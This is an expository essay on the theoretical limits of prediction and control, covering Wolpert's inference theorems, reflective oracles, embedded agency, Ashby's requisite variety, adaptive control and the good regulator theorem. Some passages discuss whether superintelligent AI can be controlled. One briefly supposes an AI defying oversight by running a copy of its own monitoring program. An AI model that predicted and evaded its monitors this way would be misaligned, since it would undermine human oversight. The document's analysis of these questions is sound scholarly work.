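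Wolpert also considers devices that are right only some of the time. He scores accuracy so that 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. If each of two devices has two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their scores for inferring each other is at most ¼, so they cannot both score above ½. Both can reach ½ by always answering one of two questions correctly and guessing on the other, which makes them right three times in four. The limit still allows each to predict the other much better than chance.

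Wolpert's definition of control is stricter than engineers' definitions. A device *controls* Γ only if, for each question of the form "Does Γ equal γ?", it can make either answer true and also reach that answer as its own conclusion. If it can merely force Γ to take any value, he calls this *semi-control*. No device can control its own conclusion in the stricter sense, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. But when an operator lights the lamp by displaying "off", the device has semi-control of the lamp, which would be enough for most people.

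The features that defeat a device can also be very artificial. One of Wolpert's examples uses the set of all states the universe could be in at one o'clock if a computer's display showed "yes" at noon. At noon the computer must answer whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock. It will be wrong even if the programmer has typed in the correct answer. The question is a roundabout way of asking what the display shows at noon, though it is worded as a question about the future. Wolpert writes of these limits that "often they are not relevant", because people usually want to infer only certain features.

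### Forecasts that come true

In two 1954 papers, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic predictions, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effects. They found that if people's response to a forecast is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in behaviour, at least one forecast will come true even after the forecaster announces it.

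Suppose an election forecaster announces a turnout of x, and the actual turnout is 0.8 − 0.5x because people stay at home when they expect many others to vote. The forecast is correct only if x = 0.8 − 0.5x. This gives 1.5x = 0.8, so x is about 53.3%.

| Announced turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|
| 20% | 70% |
| 45% | 57.5% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 100% | 30% |

The same reasoning works whenever turnout responds continuously to the forecast. Actual turnout minus forecast turnout is zero or more when the forecast is 0%, and zero or less when it is 100%. The difference must therefore equal zero at some forecast in that range, so that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

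The forecaster doesn't need to know the formula if she can try again at each election. If she first forecasts 70% and then always announces the previous turnout, the turnouts are 45%, 57.5%, 51.25% and 54.4%. Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, as with the office thermostat when its multiplier is between −1 and 0. If people reacted more than twice as strongly, the errors would grow. An accurate forecast would still exist, but she would have to calculate it instead.

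If turnout does not respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no correct forecast to publish. For example, if turnout is 70% whenever the forecast is below 60%, and 50% otherwise, then any forecast below 60% is too low and any other is too high. Turnout jumps past the point where forecast and result would have matched, just as the defiant lamp jumps between on and off.

Accurate prediction and effective control are also different goals, and the same announcement may not achieve both. An official who wanted a turnout of 70% would have to announce 20%, and could not get more than 80% whatever she announced. Announcing false forecasts would probably stop working once people noticed that they were always wrong.

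### Answering with odds

Randomness can prevent a contradiction in the lamp example, as continuity does in the turnout example. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in every case. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that it randomises its answers where it would otherwise run into a paradox.

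Such an oracle answers questions about whether a program's probability of outputting "on" is above a given threshold. The answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly at the threshold, in which case the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose the relay queries the oracle about whether the lamp will come on with probability above ½, and then does the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The lamp then comes on with probability 1 − q. If q is 1, the lamp never comes on, so "yes" is wrong. If q is 0, the lamp always comes on, so "no" is wrong. For any other q except ½, the lamp's probability of coming on is above or below ½, so the oracle should have given a definite answer instead of randomising. Only q = ½ works, because the lamp's probability of coming on is then exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random.

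This restores consistency, but the relay still does the opposite of each answer, and nobody can learn from odds of 50% whether the lamp will be lit at noon. Agents that use reflective oracles also need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge.

But an even chance is sometimes useful. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. If he follows a schedule and a burglar has a copy, the burglar can always use the other door. If he picks a door by tossing a coin each evening, the burglar runs into him half the time, even if the burglar knows how he decides. Game theorists give the same advice for rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can't exploit a player who picks at random with an equal chance of each move.

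### Agents inside their own world

Demski and Garrabrant, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through a gamepad, and can hold the whole game in his mind without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of material, and has to reason about herself as part of it.

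Most theories of rational action describe someone like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate. No program can compute AIXI's own behavior, so if the world contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this case to show that theorems about such an agent do not apply if they assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

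An agent that follows Bayes' rule can still predict nearly as well as the best model it has, even if all its models are wrong. Suppose we measure a forecaster's loss in bits, so that it loses one bit when an event it gave a 50% chance happens, and two bits when an event it gave a 25% chance happens. If the agent starts by giving a model a weight of one in a thousand, its total loss will never exceed that model's by more than about 10 bits, however long it runs and whether or not the model is true.

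This guarantee does not cover everything else the agent might want. Demski and Garrabrant list several problems that can arise when the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be unreliable, and it may misjudge what causes what. Mistakes about causes are especially bad for a controller, because it has to know what its own actions will do.

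They also describe someone trying to draw an accurate map of the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build a different route. This is the same problem as the defiant lamp, but with more possible answers. If the builders instead adjusted their plans only a little after seeing the map, an accurate map might well exist.

An agent that predicts its own choice can also have trouble evaluating the alternatives. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and has become certain, by studying its own program, that it will take the $5. To evaluate taking the $10, it has to calculate what would happen if it did. The usual formula divides by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero, and gives 0/0, which is undefined. The thermostat avoided this problem when it compared the morning temperature with the heating on and off, because it treated its own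 action as undecided. Controllers can generally do the same, so the problem is more serious for a general theory of rational choice than for practical controllers.

Demski and Garrabrant present these as gaps in theory and do not argue that embedded agents must fail. People are embedded agents, and they manage with rough models of things like tables and chairs. An agent smaller than its world might know the correct laws and starting conditions but still be able to work out their consequences only approximately.

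### Orders that nobody can obey

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Yampolskiy uses a paradox of this kind to show that no AI can obey every possible order. He considers an AI that is supposed to obey every command and is given the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. It therefore cannot follow the order consistently.

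The reasoning is valid, but it applies equally to simple machines, such as a toaster with a button marked "Disobey". Yampolskiy accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and nobody considers it a flaw that the program could not follow this order. The order also has no practical use. A more useful one, such as "Do the opposite of what I tell you next", has a clear meaning and is easy to obey. The paradox shows that a machine cannot obey every sentence that looks like a command, but users need much less than that.

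Yampolskiy has a stronger reason for pessimism. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that anything less than 100% safety is insufficient when human survival is at stake. This argument is serious, but it depends on how likely and how harmful the remaining failures would be, and the "Disobey!" example doesn't establish either.

*On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) claims that humans cannot control a superintelligent AI in any possible world. The argument depends mainly on two premises: a superintelligent AI is by definition more intelligent than every human, and anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who limited it would therefore have to be both less intelligent than the AI and at least as intelligent.

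The weak point is the premise about limiting. Rudnick discusses a fungus, *Ophiocordyceps*, that makes infected ants bite onto a leaf high in a tree, where it grows out of their bodies and infects more ants. Researchers have found it in the ants' muscles but not in their brains. He agrees that the fungus controls a more intelligent creature, but replies that his premise is only about superintelligent AIs. This answers the counterexample, but the definition of superintelligence gives no reason to think that such an AI would be different. An AI that thinks better than any human would still stop running if a less intelligent person cut its power. Rudnick also holds that instructions given to an AI before it becomes superintelligent would not count as genuine control, so his conclusion depends partly on how he defines control.

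Defiance is a practical problem when part of a system can learn what the controller predicts and has a reason to do something else. The burglar with the guard's schedule is one example, and an AI that could run a copy of its own monitoring program might be another. The guard can keep his schedule secret or toss a coin, but he can also fit good locks to both doors, which requires no prediction of where the burglar will go. The theorems prove that no controller inside a system can keep a record that distinguishes all of the system's states, or be sure of answering every question about what the system will do, but they do not rule out locks. To conclude from the theorems that control must fail, Ellen would have to show that keeping people alive depends on a distinction or answer that the controller cannot have.

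## The case that a partial model is enough

The number of distinctions a controller needs depends on how many of its disturbances require different responses. Ashby made this precise in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with his theorem, the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable states or responses something has. Control engineers have since developed methods for designing controllers from models they know to be wrong and proving that the controllers will still work.

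### Ashby's table game

Two players use a table of outcomes. The first represents the disturbances and picks a row. The second represents the regulator, sees that row, and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet, and the second player wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible.

Ashby's main example is a table with nine rows and three columns. A clock gives a simple table with 12 rows and four columns. The first player turns the hour hand to any hour, and the second may turn it back by 0, 3, 6 or 9 hours. If the hand is at 7, turning it back 6 hours takes it to 1. The second player can always bring the hand to 12, 1 or 2, but no strategy leaves fewer than three possible outcomes. This is because there are 12 disturbances (the starting hours) and only four responses, so at least one response has to be used for three or more starting hours, and the same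 response always takes different starting hours to different finishing hours.

In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes if no column of the table repeats an outcome. Suppose instead the clock has a worn ratchet, so the hand slips back to 12, 3, 6 or 9 whenever someone lets go of it. The hours 12, 1 and 2 then all end at 12 without any response, and the second player can bring the hand to 12 every time. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(k × c), which here is 12/(3 × 4), or 1. Ashby's example of such passive protection is a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust differently.

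Ashby also put the law in terms of entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. When n possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n bits. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) gives an extended form of the law, which in Ashby's letters is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D) − B

Here H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known, and B is the buffering that something like a shell provides. On the ordinary clock, B is zero. If all 12 hours are equally likely, H(D) is 3.58 bits. Four responses supply at most 2 bits, so at least 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) of uncertainty about the outcome remain. If a player chose among the four responses at random, H(R|D) would also be 2 bits, and the responses would remove none of the uncertainty about the outcome.

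Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and objects to treating it as an empirical truth. Ashby would probably have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the theorem concerns possible arrangements in a rectangular table and does not depend on experiment. Applying the law to a real system therefore requires first finding out what the table looks like for that system. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and escapes poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Two are enough because moving on at random usually works well enough whatever the trouble is, even though a count of every chemical in the water might suggest that the bacterium needs thousands of responses.

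A regulator can have enough responses and still fail. In another of Ashby's tables, the regulator has four moves against five disturbances and can always obtain outcome *a*, but it can never obtain *c*. Responses also need to be strong enough. A heater with a thousand settings and a maximum of one kilowatt has plenty of variety but can't keep a house warm in a blizzard, while a large boiler with only an on-off switch might. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) extends the law to require enough complexity at every scale, from fine adjustments to large ones. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same idea, that a regulator able to respond on a large scale can counter large changes using only a coarse description of its environment. Chin and colleagues add that only the variety a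 system will actually use counts, so a powerful boiler doesn't help at the weekend if the landlord has programmed it to stay off.

### Small regulators and large systems

Ashby used the law to explain how a small regulator can sometimes manage a very large system, such as an economy or a diseased ecosystem. The regulator has to control only the essential variables, and he argued that the difficulty usually comes mainly from the variety of disturbances that threaten them, not from the system's size. For an automatic pilot, the essential variables are yaw, pitch and roll. Gusts, uneven engines and passengers walking about all disturb the aircraft, but the automatic pilot has to deal only with their effects on those three angles.

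An office with 20 identical windows, each open or shut, has 1,048,576 possible combinations. If air temperature is the only essential variable, the number of open windows is roughly all that matters, so the heating has 21 cases to deal with. If a caretaker opens them all in the morning and shuts them all at night, there are only two cases. Ashby called a regularity like the caretaker's habit a constraint, and wrote that discovering one may convert "regulation impossible" to "regulation possible".

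He discussed repetition at more length than any other constraint. Suppose three kinds of disturbance can affect a laboratory water bath: a cold draught, sunshine, or someone putting a cold flask in it. Over 400 disturbances there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. No one could build a regulator that stored a separate plan for each sequence, but a regulator with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, can handle them all.

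Ashby observed that living systems on Earth tend to consist of loosely coupled subsystems. The cows in a herd, for example, affect one another much less than the limbs of one cow do. This weakens Ellen's argument from the fast-growing number of pairs of components, because counting every possible pair probably exaggerates the variety that a regulator must meet. However, the parts of the machinery Ellen describes might be more tightly coupled than those of living systems usually are.

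Ashby thought that regulation was sometimes impossible. If a regulator's capacity is fixed and it has already exploited every constraint, rearranging its internals will not let it do more. An ecologist might have to choose which infections to fight, and an organism that cannot regulate well enough dies, which Ashby called "an extremely common outcome". Whether people could survive alongside self-sufficient machinery would depend on how many kinds of disturbance requiring different responses the machinery created. Neither Ellen nor his critics have counted them, and it is hard to see how anyone could before such machinery exists.

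### Controlling two parts with one measurement

The two departments whose backlogs make work for each other show how little a controller may need to know. Left alone, the sum of their deviations grows by 10% at each step. Now add a controller that measures only the sum, and subtracts 0.3 of it from each part:

next A = 0.5 × A + 0.6 × B − 0.3 × (A + B)

next B = 0.5 × B + 0.6 × A − 0.3 × (A + B)

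Together the two corrections remove 0.6 of the sum, so its multiplier falls from 1.1 to 0.5. Because the controller subtracts the same amount from both parts, the difference A − B still shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, both are at about 0.0005 after ten steps, compared with 1.30 without the controller.

The system can also stay stable when the designer is badly wrong about the coupling. If the true coupling is c in both directions, the sum's multiplier is c − 0.1 and the difference's is 0.5 − c. Both lie between −1 and 1 as long as c is between −0.5 and 1.1.

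| True coupling | Multiplier of the sum | Multiplier of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.7 | 1.1 | The parts move ever further apart |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | Both deviations die out |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Both deviations die out |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | Both deviations die out slowly |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 | Both deviations grow together |

The coupling doesn't even have to stay the same. If it wanders between −0.4 and 1.0, the sum and the difference each shrink by at least 10% at every step, and the controller never has to find out that anything has changed. So one number out of two, together with a poor estimate of the coupling, is enough to control this pair. (Whether the fixed 0.3 amounts to a model of the pair is the sort of question that the good regulator theorem raises.)

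The first row of the table should worry an engineer more than the last. At a coupling of −0.6, the sum that the controller reads shrinks toward zero while the gap between the two parts grows by 10% at every step. An operator who looked only at the readings would think the controller was doing very well. At 1.2 the readings themselves grow, so an operator can tell that something is wrong. The first case is a small example of the hidden effects in Ellen's argument. An operator could detect the problem by also measuring the difference between the parts, but someone would first have to suspect that the difference matters.

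### Guarantees over a set of systems

Robust control, a branch of engineering, generalises this example. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes its subject as a controller's ability to tolerate uncertainty, including uncertainty about unmodelled dynamics, which are behaviours the model leaves out. The designer specifies a set of possible systems and proves that one controller will keep all of them stable. The real system must be in the set, but the designer doesn't need to know which member it is.

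One of the main tools is the small-gain theorem. The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal passing through it, with the signal's size totalled over time. Put everything the designer knows into one component, with gain g₁, and everything she does not know into another, with gain g₂. If each is stable and they feed each other in a loop, the whole is stable whenever

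g₁ × g₂ < 1

Any signal that goes round the loop then comes back smaller, whatever the unknown component does to its shape on the way.

For the controlled pair, the known component is the pair as designed, with a coupling of 0.6. A constant push of 1 on the sum builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2. No other input is amplified more, so g₁ is 2, and the loop is stable if the gain of the designer's error is below 0.5. This guarantees stability for any true coupling between 0.1 and 1.1. The pair is in fact stable for couplings down to −0.5, but the theorem gives a narrower range because it ignores whether a returning effect adds to the original deviation or cancels it. The theorem also covers many other kinds of error, including errors that vary over time, differ between the two directions, or are out of proportion to the deviation that causes them, as long as their gain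 stays below 0.5.

### Erring on the safe side

A conservative model predicts every real danger, though it may also predict some that don't exist. For example, a train travelling at 40 metres per second might have brakes that slow it by between 0.7 and 1.3 metres per second every second, depending on its load and how wet the rails are. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it lies between 615 and 1,143 metres. A signalling system that always allows 1,143 metres needs no model of the load or the weather. No train will overrun, but many will stop half a kilometre early, and the line will carry fewer trains.

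Conservative models also partly compensate for the proven limit that an embedded controller cannot distinguish all the states of its system. If the controller's record is the same for four states and one of them is dangerous, the controller can treat all four as dangerous.

This works only if a safe action is available and false alarms don't do too much harm. An aircraft over the ocean can't stop the way a train can. Caution about one danger can also increase another, as when someone leaves the heating on to protect the pipes and the office becomes too hot to work in. A model is conservative only if conditions never get worse than the worst case it assumes. If ice reduces the train's deceleration to 0.4 m/s², below the assumed minimum, the train needs 2,000 metres to stop.

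### Parts that learn

A robust controller is guaranteed to work only for systems in the stated set, and the proof gives no reason to believe that the real system is one of them. Engineers have to justify the set by testing, by physics, or by installing something that enforces it, as a fuse limits current. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, acknowledge that even very accurate models are virtually never exact. They also point out that engineers who don't know the system they have to control cannot tell whether what they want from it is achievable.

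As Ellen objects, learning machinery can leave any set its designers fixed in advance. Suppose the coupling between the two departments starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.01 a week as they find new ways to pass work to each other. After 50 weeks it reaches 1.1, and a controller that has worked for almost a year begins to fail. A wider range would only postpone the failure, unless something stopped the coupling from rising.

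Adaptive control lets the controller change as well. Suppose the coupling is 1.3. Without control, the sum would be multiplied by 1.8 at each step. The controller subtracts 60% of the sum, so it still grows by 20%. An adaptive controller can calculate this from two successive readings and increase what it subtracts from each part from 0.3 to 0.65 of the sum, so that the sum halves at each step again. But once the coupling passes 1.5, the difference between the parts grows, and no adjustment can stop it because this controller neither measures nor affects the difference.

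The history of adaptive control gives some reason for caution. Karl Åström, a leading figure in the field, recalls in his lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) a "brave era" in the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers developed an idea, built a system and flew it without analysing it first. He lists the crash of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967 among the disasters in flight tests. Theorists proved during the 1970s that some adaptive controllers were stable, but only under strong assumptions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) assumes, for what it calls the ideal case, that the designer knows how long the system takes to respond, whether an action pushes it up or down, and an upper limit on how complicated its dynamics are.

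In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens when the real system has fast dynamics that the model omits. They found two components with infinite gain inside the adaptive loop. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only when the gains around the loop multiply to less than 1, so it guarantees nothing here, however small the omitted part is. In practice, if the signal the controller was trying to follow oscillated steadily at certain frequencies, the controller could keep strengthening its own response until it excited the fast dynamics and the whole system became unstable. When a journal published the work, as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), the editor added a commentary by Åström because engineers had been arguing about it for years.

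*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews this counterexample along with other failures. One of them, called bursting, follows from something Ashby had noticed about good regulators. If a water bath holds its temperature perfectly, the temperature record contains no information about the draughts and cold flasks that disturbed it. Similarly, when an adaptive controller keeps the sum near zero, its readings contain very little information about the coupling. Noise can then make its estimates drift until it controls badly and the deviations become large. The controller uses these deviations to correct its estimates, and the system settles until the next burst.

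Engineers have found remedies for these failures. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) covers a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the one in the Rohrs counterexample. It proves that all the signals stay bounded if the controller uses projection, which keeps its adjustable settings within a range chosen beforehand. This rules out runaway growth but doesn't guarantee that the system reaches its target. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that in another adaptive design the effect of any disturbance fades at least geometrically. The gain is therefore finite, so the small-gain theorem can show that the design tolerates some unmodelled dynamics. The result also covers systems whose coefficients change slowly within a known set.

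These remedies bring back limits that someone has to specify in advance, such as how far and how fast the system may change and how much the model may omit. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adaptive controllers rely on approximate models that may hold only near a particular operating point, and that guarantees allowing for unmodelled dynamics are generally not global. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller stays stable as long as the unmodelled part is below a fixed threshold. A larger neural network may leave less of the system unmodelled, but it can also lower that threshold.

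Adaptive control therefore answers Ellen's objection for parts that learn within known limits, which probably include most learning systems that engineers would knowingly connect to a power station. For machinery that redesigns itself, someone would have to find or enforce such limits, and Ellen would expect the machinery to outgrow whatever enforced them. Even within the limits, adaptation can come too late. Anderson and Gevers warn that signals may become extremely large before an adaptive controller settles down. A chemical plant might survive that with some damage, but if the signal is the concentration of a poison in the air, lowering it eventually would not help.

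## Whether a good controller must contain a model

The controller that steadies the two departments only multiplies one reading by a fixed number, 0.3. Its designer needed some idea of how the departments affect each other to choose that number, but it isn't obvious that the controller itself contains a model of them. A famous theorem seems to require one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown that making a model is necessary rather than optional. They thought this would reassure anyone modeling, say, airport traffic, and give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates well would have to model its surroundings. Ellen cites the theorem as one of the limits on his control loop, and people who hold that control needs a complete model often rely on it.

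### What Conant and Ashby proved

The setting resembles Ashby's table game. The system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and together they determine the outcome Z. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator has perfect information about the state and may choose its response partly at random. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as the table allows. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same state, so it follows a mapping from states to responses.

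*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through the proof using a table with three states. The same steps apply to an office where the day is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and the regulator can turn on the heating, do nothing, or run a fan.

| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | comfortable | too warm | too warm |
| Nothing | too cold | comfortable | too warm |
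| Fan | too cold | comfortable | comfortable |

Suppose the regulator runs the fan on hot days, does nothing on mild days, and turns on the heating with probability 1/2 on cold days. The office is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. The entropy rises to 0.92 bits if the regulator never heats on cold days, and falls to zero if it always does, because the office is then always comfortable.

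The same reasoning works for any table. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two led to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. Always choosing the response that leads to it in that state would make the two probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state.

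The regulator may still choose at random when either choice works equally well. On a mild day, for example, the office is comfortable whether the fan runs or not. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that does this "unnecessarily complex" and replace the random choice with a fixed one. The regulator then has one response for each state, which completes the proof.

### The gap between the title and the theorem

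The title covers every good regulator, but Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary. They also use "model" for any fixed rule that assigns responses to states, and such a rule can discard much of the information about the state. In the office example, a regulator that runs the fan on both mild and hot days is still optimal, but nobody could tell from its responses whether a day was mild or hot.

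A rule can even discard all information about what it regulates. Suppose the landlord installs an air conditioner that keeps the office comfortable on any day if left on "auto". Leaving it there is an optimal policy with no randomness, so by this definition a dial fixed on "auto" is a model of the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also raises the case of a regulator that always makes the same response, and recommends treating the theorem as a neat result about entropy that has little to do with models. Conant and Ashby had seen the danger when they reviewed several definitions of a structural match between two systems, and remarked that one could apparently make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions.

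The theorem therefore does not support the idea that control needs a complete model. A rule that maps a million states to two responses satisfies the theorem. Low entropy also does not guarantee a desirable outcome. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long introduction to the theorem, gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F, or about 177 °C.

The theorem is also limited to optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby considered regulators that respond to errors inferior, because they can act only after an error has occurred. Their example of better regulation was a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose blood temperature rises without falling first because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. A thermostat that lets an office vary between 18 and 22 °C when a better one could hold it at 20 °C is not optimal, so the theorem has no bearing on whether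 it contains a model.

### Wentworth's repair

The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion. He guessed at its main idea and worked out his own version. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that a regulator that copies the state as its response would count as a model, and that a regulator with perfect information never has to work anything out.

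Wentworth first supposes that the regulator receives only data, such as meter readings, from which the state could be worked out exactly. The simplest optimal regulator then responds to the state and ignores everything else in the data. It behaves as if it had worked out the state, though it may not do so internally. If the data leave the state uncertain, and the regulator aims for the best average result instead of the lowest entropy, its response depends only on the probability of each state given the data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on this version and also allows for noise in the outcomes.

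To show that a regulator must store a model, Wentworth gives it a memory that it must use sparingly. The regulator receives data, keeps a summary, and only later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. Suppose a caretaker studies the forecast and leaves a note for the night guard, who may have to drain the pipes. A burst pipe costs £1,000, so draining is worthwhile if it costs less than £1,000 times the chance of a burst. If draining always costs £200, the caretaker only has to write down whether the chance is above 20%. But suppose the cost could be anything up to £1,000 and the guard learns it at midnight. Chances of 30% and 31% then require different decisions if draining costs £305, so the caretaker has to write down the chance itself.

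Wentworth proves the general version. Suppose the regulator decides optimally, stores as little as it can, and may face tasks so varied that any two different sets of probabilities would call for different decisions in at least one task. Its memory must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the data. This is a model in the ordinary sense, but it contains no more than the data justify. For example, the caretaker can write "30%" without knowing whether the pipes will burst. If the tasks are less varied, as when draining always costs £200, the regulator can store less.

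### Cancelling a draught exactly

Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, explains that to control perfectly against a given class of disturbances, a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates them. The simplest case is a constant disturbance of unknown size.

Let x be the office's deviation from 20 °C. Suppose that without heating the office would keep 80% of its deviation from one step to the next, and that an open window removes another degree at every step. A thermostat that adds heat equal to 0.3 times the shortfall gives

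next x = 0.8x − 0.3x − 1 = 0.5x − 1

This settles at x = −2, so the office stays at 18 °C. Raising the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7 warms it only to 18.9 °C. No thermostat of this kind can reach 20 °C, because it would stop heating at that temperature while the window kept cooling the room.

Now add a standing level of heat, h, which rises by a tenth of the shortfall at each step and otherwise stays where it is:

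next x = 0.5x + h − 1

next h = h − 0.1x

If the office starts at 18 °C with h at zero, it stays within a tenth of a degree of 20 °C from the ninth step onwards, and h settles at 1. The controller's rule does not include the strength of the draught. The controller would also cancel any other constant draught, and would still work if the 80% were somewhat wrong, because h stops changing only when x is zero. Engineers call this integral action, since h is a running total of past errors.

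Once the office is at 20 °C, the error is zero and does not indicate how much heat is needed, yet the heating must continue at whatever constant level the draught requires. The controller therefore needs something like h, a part that holds any value it has reached when it receives no input, so that next h = h. A constant draught d follows the same rule, next d = d, and this shared rule is the internal model. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular daily wave, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of one day.

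The controller contains a model of the disturbance but not of the office. Once everything has settled, h equals the strength of the draught, and nothing in the controller represents the walls or the radiators. Ruffini notes that the principle requires no knowledge of the controlled system beyond what is needed to keep it stable.

A controller without an internal model can still be good enough. Suppose the draught varies unpredictably, adding or removing up to one degree at each step. If the plain thermostat starts with a deviation of at most 2 degrees, the next deviation is at most half that plus 1, which is again at most 2. The office therefore always stays between 18 and 22 °C, even though the controller contains nothing that could generate the draughts.

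The original internal model principle applies to linear systems whose rules do not change with time. Extensions to nonlinear systems need further conditions and usually guarantee success only near the intended operating point. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a more abstract version that does not require linear equations. In this version, a controller counts as a model of a system if its states summarise the system's states and continue to do so as both change. A 24-hour timer is a model of the day by this definition. Position 12 represents every noon, whatever the weather, and an hour later the timer is at 13 and the time is 13:00.

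To conclude that the controller models the whole system in this way, the theorem assumes that the system eventually reaches its target from any starting point and stays there, and that the controller then runs without using any readings, as the timer does. Concluding that the controller models the environment alone requires a further assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate, that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. They also point out that the assumption about readings fails when a controller has to react to noise to stay within a margin around its target. The plain thermostat does this when it keeps the office within 2 degrees, so this version of the principle doesn't apply to it.

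### The Watt governor

The usual example of control without a model is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. An engine slows down when someone connects another loom to it and speeds up when someone disconnects one. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes how the governor compensates. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

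The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that thinking might not require mental representations. Someone who treated controlling the engine's speed as a computing task would build one module to measure the speed and another to adjust the steam. The governor does not have separate modules for these tasks, and van Gelder denied that anything in it represents the engine's speed.

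Weinberger shows that the governor doesn't keep the engine's speed constant, although writers usually say it does. The engine runs slightly slower under a heavier load, for the same reason that the office settled at 18 °C. More looms need more steam, the valve admits more steam only when the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only when the engine turns more slowly. If losing one revolution per minute opens the valve enough to drive one more loom, an engine with five extra looms settles five revolutions per minute below its old speed. Integral action would remove this error, but the governor was useful without it because the speed depends only weakly on the load.

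Whether the governor contains a model depends on the definition. The angle of its arms varies with the speed, which is enough for a mapping like Conant and Ashby's, but it contains no generator of constant loads, so it lacks the internal model that exact control would require. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both theorems define an internal model so broadly that the term covers systems that use none. The objection is strong against Conant and Ashby's theorem, given the dial glued to "auto", but weaker against integral action, in which h comes to equal a draught that no sensor measured.

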